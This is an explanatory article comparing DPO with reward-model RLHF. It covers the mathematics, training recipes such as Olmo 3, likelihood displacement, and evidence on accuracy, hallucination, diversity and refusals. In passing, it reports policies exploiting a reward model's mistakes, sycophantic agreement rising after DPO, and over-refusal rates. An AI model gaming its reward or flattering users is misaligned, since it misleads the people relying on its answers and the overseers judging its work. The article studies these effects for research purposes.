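# Direct preference optimisation versus reward-model RLHF: accuracy, hallucination, diversity and refusals

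## The two training methods and the claimed trade

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. In the usual form of RLHF, developers use these judgments to train a reward model that scores answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and it is now a regular stage in openly documented training recipes.

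In theory, DPO and reward-model RLHF optimise the same objective. It therefore seems odd to claim, as some do, that DPO gives up accuracy and adds false statements in exchange for more fluent or more varied text.

### From imitation to comparison

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers to a collection of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains why developers rarely stop there. Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and there is seldom one correct answer to imitate for qualities like tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

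Such a comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the South African president is. One model gives only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more polished and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the user's choice. Both methods learn about quality only from labels like this one.

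To get from labels to training, both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. DPO depends on the fact that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities the same.

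The formula is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ from one another. A single hidden score cannot represent either. Since both methods use the formula in their standard form, this limitation does not favour one over the other.

### Reward-model RLHF, step by step

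Starting from the SFT model, developers make a copy and add a layer on top that outputs a single number. They train this copy, the reward model $r_\phi$, on the preference pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Training the reward model is ordinary classification. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores higher. Once trained, the model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers no annotator has seen. This makes it useful but also risky, because its scores far from the training data are extrapolations.

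Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

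The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and beta sets the price of moving. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for this job, training runs in a loop:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. These need no labels.
2. The policy generates an answer to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the trainer subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$. An answer that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference model would loses about 2.3 beta.
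4. PPO changes the policy's weights so that answers with better results than expected become more probable and the others less so. It limits the size of each update.
5. The loop starts again with fresh answers from the updated policy.

Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward, which is the baseline for judging whether an answer is "better than expected". The value model also spreads the credit for a whole answer over its individual tokens.

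According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Liu and colleagues add that an unpenalised policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes without giving better answers.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues begin with exactly the objective above and work out what its solution must look like. The derivation takes four steps.

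**Step 1: find the optimal policy.** For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of reward over beta:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_r]$. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi_r$.

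Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward one point higher. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with beta at 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with beta at 0.1. A small beta therefore leaves very little variety even if the reward is perfect.

The trouble with this formula is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute that in practice.

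**Step 2: solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the reward can be read off from the policy that is optimal for it.

**Step 3: substitute into the preference model.** The Bradley-Terry model uses the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and the expression from step 2 can replace each reward.

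**Step 4. The normalising term cancels.** $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the other leaves zero.

What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. The surviving part of each answer's reward is

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

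and developers can fit it to preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$, so the language model now serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function, some reward function of the DPO form implies the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

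Training on each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The size of the push depends on the pair's weight, which is larger the worse the policy currently orders the pair. Every pair starts with a weight of one half because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

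The algebra shows that the two methods have the same optimum if Bradley-Terry holds and the data are good enough, but this does not guarantee that a finite training run on a fixed set of pairs will reach it.

### What each method needs

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory, while DPO keeps two. The other practical differences result from where each method gets the answers it trains on.

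| | Reward-model RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory while the policy trains | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Policy and reference models |
| Fresh answers during training | Yes, at every step | No |
| Preference pairs | Needed to train the reward model | Needed to train the policy |
| Extra prompts without labels | Usable | Not usable in the standard method |

Generating the fresh answers can use more computing power than any other part of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a reinforcement learning run for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Generating answers took about five times as much computing power as learning from them. Those answers contained long reasoning and averaged over 10,000 tokens, so a run on ordinary chat would need less computing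 power, but it would still have to generate text at every step.

DPO avoids this but depends on whoever made the dataset. Ideally, the pairs come from the SFT model that training starts from. When they come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. Iterative DPO repeats the procedure on new answers from the current policy, often labelled by a reward model, which makes the two methods harder to tell apart in practice.

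### Learned rewards and checked rewards

Many recent results labelled "RL versus DPO" concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check rather than a model of human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues describe several checks. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs the answer against test cases. For instructions with precise constraints, it tests whether the answer meets all of them.

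If an RLVR run beats a DPO run on a mathematics test, that is weak evidence about reward-model RLHF, because the RLVR run had access to the correct answers during training. A reward model learns only from preference pairs, as DPO does.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with any reward, so a run that uses it could be either RLVR or reward-model RLHF. Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. Olmo 3's developers built their RLVR stage on it. The experiments in *Ultra-DPO* (2026) are reward-model RLHF without PPO, because they use GRPO with a learned reward on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue.

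Some training stages combine methods. Olmo 3's last stage is called RLVR, but about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model are general chat, where another language model grades each answer from 0 to 1. That judge is a general-purpose model following a grading prompt and was not trained on preference pairs for this purpose. The stage also drops the KL penalty, so it differs from the textbook RLHF objective in two ways.

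### How current recipes order the stages

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data and the model from each training stage. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, goes through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

The developers built those 200,000 pairs without having people compare the answers. For each prompt, they took the chosen answer from a fairly strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B. They call this approach delta learning, and its premise is that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. A development run supports this. The 7-billion-parameter model started with an average benchmark score of 70.3, which fell to 64.5 after further SFT on the chosen answers alone but rose to 72.9 after DPO on the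 pairs. The developers used DPO here to improve reasoning, whereas its original use was to train models on human preferences.

The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, follows the same order. Its roughly 260,000 preference pairs also include some that a GPT model judged and some multi-turn conversations. In the chat data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, because otherwise the policy learns to write longer answers.

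Besides length, training can unintentionally teach a model sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that flatters the user. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of it than DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone. Both runs used the same loss, so the difference came from the pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) similarly find in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the stage at which Olmo 3 loses most of its output diversity depends on the training data.

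Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the DPO stage helps. Their 7B reasoning model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, RLVR alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR raised it to 74.1. These are single runs and the gaps are small, but the results suggest that the two stages complement each other.

The same order appears in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents the previous generation of these models, and in the Tülu 3 recipe. The SmolLM developers stopped after DPO. None of these recipes has a classic reward-model RLHF stage, so their stage-by-stage scores cannot show how DPO compares with reward-model RLHF.

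In the 32B Instruct model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, from 42.2 to 69.7, and the reinforcement learning stage then lowered it to 59.8. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 after DPO and to 57.9 after reinforcement learning. That last gain came from training on mathematics problems with known answers, starting from the DPO model, so these results don't show that DPO is generally better for style and reinforcement learning for accuracy. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the DPO checkpoint scored highest, with 28.5 against 23.7 before DPO and 25.0 after reinforcement learning.

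### Taking the claimed trade apart

The claim bundles together qualities that researchers measure in quite different ways:

- Accuracy is whether the answer is right on a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or a program.
- False statements, or hallucinations, are wrong or unsupported assertions presented as fact. A model can be good at algebra and still invent details in a biography.
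- Fluency is how well the text reads.
- Diversity is how much the answers differ, in wording or in meaning, when someone samples the model repeatedly.
- Refusals matter in two directions, since a model should decline harmful requests and should not decline harmless ones.

There is a trade only if, with the same starting model and data, each method does better than the other on at least one of accuracy, hallucination, diversity and refusals. If PPO does better on all four, DPO is the worse method and its only advantage is convenience. If the two are equally accurate but DPO's output is less varied, DPO has a disadvantage with no gain to offset it.

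The full claim is hard to find in print. Rafailov and colleagues claimed something close to an outright win for DPO, rather than a trade. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also reports an outright win rather than a trade, but for PPO, which did better in every experiment on dialogue and code.

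*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) reports results that go against the claim. When the methods were applied to the same 7B model, DPO was among the best for factual accuracy, while PPO best combined conciseness with proactivity, the paper's term for offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request.

Surveys also describe a different trade, in which DPO is simpler but produces worse results. Xiao and colleagues write that DPO is easier to optimise but generalises less well, and they rate it as weaker on unfamiliar prompts and complex reasoning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO may be less effective at exploring diverse outputs, contrary to the claim that it increases variety. These are general assessments of the literature, not new measurements, so they deserve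 less weight than a controlled comparison.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a trade involving fluency in models that answer in Hausa. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the false refusal rate to 0.110, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. But the refusals became badly written, with 94 to 95% rated low quality, whereas SFT alone had produced medium or high quality refusals in 32 to 45% of cases. DPO therefore gained precision and lost fluency, which is again the opposite of the claimed trade. The study compares DPO after SFT with SFT alone, so it doesn't show what reward-model RLHF would have done with the same data.

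The part of the claim most likely to be true concerns the preference labels. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that both RLHF and DPO can reinforce hallucinations when the people or models judging the responses reward fluency and confidence over correctness. If the user in the South African example had preferred a polished answer with the wrong name in it, a reward model would have learned to score such answers highly, and DPO would have directly made them more probable. Switching from DPO to RLHF on the same preference pairs is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

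## Why the two methods can produce different models

DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same ideal solution in theory. This result assumes that the preference data determine the relative quality of every possible answer, that the networks can represent the ideal solution, and that training reaches it. None of these assumptions holds for a real language model, so the two methods can produce different models.

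PPO can get more out of a set of preference pairs than DPO does, even though generating new answers adds no new human judgments, because its reward model and KL penalty both act on whatever the policy currently writes. DPO's loss covers only the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't respond if the policy drifts towards some third answer. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO's KL constraint holds at the ideal solution but doesn't restrain the policy on the way there.

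### Answers missing from the preference pairs

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* contains a theorem that, for a given preference dataset, every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises that loss.

PPO's solutions are also DPO solutions because, as derived in the previous section, a reward model and its optimal policy have the same loss on the preference pairs. The paper uses an example with three possible answers and one preference pair to show that DPO also has other solutions.

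| | Answer 1 (chosen) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and the reference model gives these two answers equal probability and a third, unjudged answer zero probability. If the policy gives answer 1 probability $a$ and answer 2 probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so the policy can minimise the loss while giving the third answer a probability of 0.9. PPO's optimal policy gives the third answer zero probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by some factor.

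The example requires the reference model to give answer 3 a probability of exactly zero, but language models compute probabilities with softmax, which never outputs zero. Suppose the reference model instead gives answer 3 a one-in-a-million chance. With beta at 0.1, the DPO solution in the table is then also the best policy for a reward model that scores answer 3 about 1.5 points above answer 1. That reward model fits the pairs because none of them includes answer 3. When every answer has a nonzero reference probability and the reward model can output any score, the two methods have the same set of solutions.

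*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) raises two other objections to this kind of example. The example lets the reward implied by DPO be arbitrarily wrong, and it assumes that the chosen answer wins every comparison, which under Bradley-Terry would require an infinite difference in reward. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that DPO does worse in practice.

The paper's toy experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a probability being zero. It has eight prompts and eight possible answers, with one correct answer per prompt, and the preference data cover only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes, giving high scores to some answers outside the data, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting them. The setup is very small, so we can't tell from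 it how often the same thing happens in a language model.

Song and colleagues make the coverage argument more carefully. They assume that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping the scores. The KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\beta$. If $R'$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, the limit is 20. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is a logarithm of a probability ratio and can grow without bound. Song and colleagues construct a policy whose implied rewards are almost exactly right on answers the reference model would give, but whose KL divergence is infinite.

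They conclude that DPO needs the data to cover every answer that any policy might give, while RLHF needs coverage only of answers from policies near the reference model. Their construction again uses an answer with zero reference probability. A real language model technically has the coverage that DPO needs, but so little of it that the resulting guarantee is useless. The guarantee for RLHF is never worse and can be much better, but it can also be loose, since a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model may still make a few answers enormously more probable than the reference model does. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also doubt whether DPO training would ever reach the policy in the construction.

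Song and colleagues measured the drift in real models. They compared DPO with HyPO, a hybrid that uses the same loss and the same pairs but adds a KL penalty on fresh answers from the policy. These answers need no labels. The results below are for summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | KL from the reference model | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
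| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

DPO drifts, and limiting that drift on the policy's own answers, as HyPO does, improves the summaries. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the same task, so uncontrolled drift probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

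The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model scored 74.9, DPO 73.6 and HyPO 73.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the original scored 43.9, DPO 45.0 and HyPO 45.6. If drift were a major source of wrong answers here, HyPO's extra penalty should have changed the scores more.

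### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

DPO can also lower the average log probability of the chosen answers it trains on, over a training run that improves the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

A small example shows how both can be true. It uses one pair of answers, a beta of 0.1, and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of 0.20.

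| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rejected answer | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| All other answers together | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 |

The chosen answer's implied reward after training is $0.1 \times \ln(0.10/0.20) = -0.069$, and the rejected answer's is $0.1 \times \ln(0.01/0.20) = -0.300$. The gap between them is 0.230, and $-\log\sigma(0.230)$ is about 0.585. The chosen answer's probability has halved, but the loss still falls because the rejected answer's probability has dropped by 95%. The 0.29 of probability that the two answers lost has moved to answers that do not appear in the calculation.

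The policy could have reached the same loss by raising the chosen answer's probability to 0.30 and lowering the rejected one's to 0.03, so the loss does not distinguish between the two outcomes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as the root of the problem and adds a term to the loss that discourages changes in the pair's total probability. If that total stayed at 0.40 in the example, the chosen answer's probability would have to rise to about 0.36 to reach the same loss.

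Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers become more likely. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

They found both kinds in a deliberately simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt at a time. They measured the largest fall in the chosen token's probability in each run and averaged it over ten runs.

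| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

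Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". Long answers and conflicting training examples, which earlier papers had suggested as causes, cannot explain this result because the training used only one prompt and one-token answers.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a language model represents text. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and compares it with another list for each token, called the token's unembedding. Tokens whose unembeddings point in a similar direction to the hidden embedding get a high probability. DPO pushes the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's unembedding and away from the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out. The remaining difference can point in a direction that has little to do with either token's meaning, and tokens whose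 unembeddings point in that direction become more probable.

For longer answers, they derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Write $H_w$ for the sum of the model's hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the same sum along the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

and higher values should mean more displacement. To test this, they sorted a standard preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by the score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the further the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they became more probable. Counting how many characters or words differ between the two answers, as an earlier paper had proposed, did not predict the effect.

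Near-duplicates are common in preference data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, give an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers say that Dan got a coke from the cooler, and the chosen one adds only that Dan is the protagonist. They also found that the chosen answers lost probability on held-out test pairs, so displacement is not limited to the training examples. Their remedy, shrinking the rejected answer's part of the loss, keeps the chosen answers more probable, but the model then separates chosen from rejected answers less well.

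The most worrying result in Razin and colleagues' paper is that DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Both models already refused most such requests before the training. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers, and a judge marked refusals as better than non-refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. Test prompts showed similar drops.

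Refusal rates fell because both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Poor coverage does not explain the drop well, because the pairs came from the models being trained. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates as intended. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

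A falling probability for the chosen answer is not always a bad sign, because the chosen answer is only the better of two and the model may be able to give a better one. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible answers described by 16 features, using preference data that covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the chosen answers less probable and the unseen best answer more probable. When Song and colleagues removed the features, so that training on one answer gave no information about the others, DPO moved probability to unseen answers whether or not they were good.

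This also means that displacement alone does not distinguish the two methods. They differ because PPO would sample the answers that gain probability, and the reward model would score them. If the "No over Never" policy began to output "Yes", a decent reward model could give that answer a low score. Razin and colleagues did not run PPO on their refusal data, so this remains a prediction.

Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found worse mathematics and reasoning after DPO, and suggests that displacement hurts because only a few answers to such problems are correct. But DPO greatly improved the Olmo 3 models' mathematics, so the risk depends on the preference pairs used.

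### What the networks can represent

The methods could still differ even if the data were unlimited and training always found the minimum, because a network of a given size can represent only some functions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens under each combination of these limits on the networks. They judge both methods by the same objective, true reward minus the KL penalty.

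| | The reward network can represent the true reward | The reward network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy network can represent the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **The policy network cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either method can win |

When the reward model can represent the correct reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the correct reward and then searches for the best policy the network can represent. DPO searches for the policy whose implied reward best fits the preference pairs, which can be a different policy. Online DPO doesn't necessarily remove this difference, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble that of RLHF.

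If only the reward network is too weak to represent the true reward, RLHF optimises against a wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't train a separate reward model. If the policy network is also too weak, the result depends on whether RLHF's reward model is better than the reward implied by DPO's policy. The two methods perform equally well if their networks can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and in that case online DPO can outperform both.

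An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows how a weak policy network can make DPO harmful. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C.

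DPO raises $\theta$ because this makes A more probable than C, as the labels require, but it also makes B, the best answer, less probable. With beta at 2, DPO settles near $\theta = 0.5$, where A has a probability of 50.7%, B 18.6% and C 30.7%, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$, since it maximises the average reward over all the policy's outputs. Poor coverage doesn't explain the difference, because the reference model gives all three answers equal probability here, and neither does noise in the labels.

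A language model has billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so it too must change many answers together. This example doesn't show how much that worsens the answers in practice.

It is also hard to say which cell of Shi and colleagues' table describes a real project. Developers sometimes use a reward model far smaller than the policy, which would seem to favour DPO. In OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. But the policy's task is harder, because a reward model only has to score a finished answer. The ideal policy has to set the right probability for every token, which depends on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to produce them. A network large enough to be a good reward model may therefore be too small to be the ideal policy.

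Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using online DPO and three random seeds. They used an existing harmlessness model in place of the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weakened policy, and DPO did better with the weakened reward model. With both weakened, RLHF did worse, which they attributed to a particularly poor reward model.

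This could explain why each method won outright in one of the two studies described in the previous section. According to Shi and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues used a fairly weak reward model when they found DPO ahead of PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found PPO clearly ahead when the reward signal was perfect. Shi and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

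### Simple preferences and small datasets

RLHF may have another advantage when data is limited. People often judge answers by only a few of the many features a network could track. Shi and colleagues model this with a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features, and ask how well each method recovers the reward from $n$ preference pairs.

The paper's example has $n$ preference pairs and $d$ features, of which $k$ matter. The reward model's squared error can shrink to the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

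This is again because the policy has more to learn. In the example, where answers are two tokens long, the true reward for the first token depends on only a few features, and a reward model can exploit this. The ideal policy's probability for that token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next. That brings in all the other features, so DPO no longer has a simple pattern to find.

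Achieving the fast rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical procedure, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. This is smaller than $d/n$ only if $n$ is below about $d^2/(k \log d)$, but their lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$. The proven advantage therefore holds only for the impractical procedure. The theorem also does not extend directly to answers of three or more tokens.

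Experiments by Shi and colleagues make the general idea more believable. They trained reward models and DPO models, both starting from GPT-2 Large, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for either overall quality or safety. With less data, the reward models recovered the preferences better than the DPO models did. This result only covers judging answers, and GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, may not be a good guide to current models.

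### A reference model that prefers the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have different objectives even in theory, unless the reference model is good enough. Their condition is that, for every pair,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

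If this condition fails, the ideal RLHF policy still gives the rejected answer at least as much probability as the chosen one. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the chosen one, the chosen answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and beta is 0.1. The ideal policy improves the chosen answer's odds by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the rejected answer is still about 13.5 times as probable.

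The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the objectives differ. According to the paper's own appendix, the substitution behind DPO works whether or not the condition holds. The paper's remaining argument is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, so DPO pushes the gap towards infinity while RLHF stops at a finite one. The DPO loss does keep falling if every comparison of the two answers has the same winner, but so does the reward-model loss, whether or not the pair meets the condition. If the labels vary as Bradley-Terry assumes, so that a slightly better answer wins only slightly more than half the time, the DPO loss has its minimum exactly at the RLHF solution. In the example above, both methods would leave the rejected answer 13.5 times as probable.

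The paper is more useful as a warning about the reference model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on an UltraFeedback dataset, with beta at 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs failed the condition. Length may explain some of these failures, because a chosen answer that is longer than the rejected one will often start out with a lower total probability. Still, a falling DPO loss doesn't mean that the model has come to favour the chosen answers.

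Yang, Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data. Starting from this model, DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while their modified loss, which pushes harder on such pairs, reached 27.6%. They did not run reward-model RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done better.

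### What this predicts for accuracy, false statements and variety

These papers mostly measure rewards and probabilities. To get from there to the claimed trade takes some inference, and the predictions below are conditional.

| Mechanism | Accuracy | Hallucination | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers missing from the data | DPO is worse if the unseen answers that gain are wrong | DPO is worse if those answers contain false statements | Either direction |
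| Likelihood displacement | DPO is at risk where few answers are correct | Depends on which answers gain | Either direction |
| Policy network too weak | RLHF is better if the labels favour correct answers | RLHF is better if the labels favour true statements | No clear prediction |
| Reward network too weak | DPO is better if the labels favour correct answers | DPO is better if the labels favour true statements | No clear prediction |
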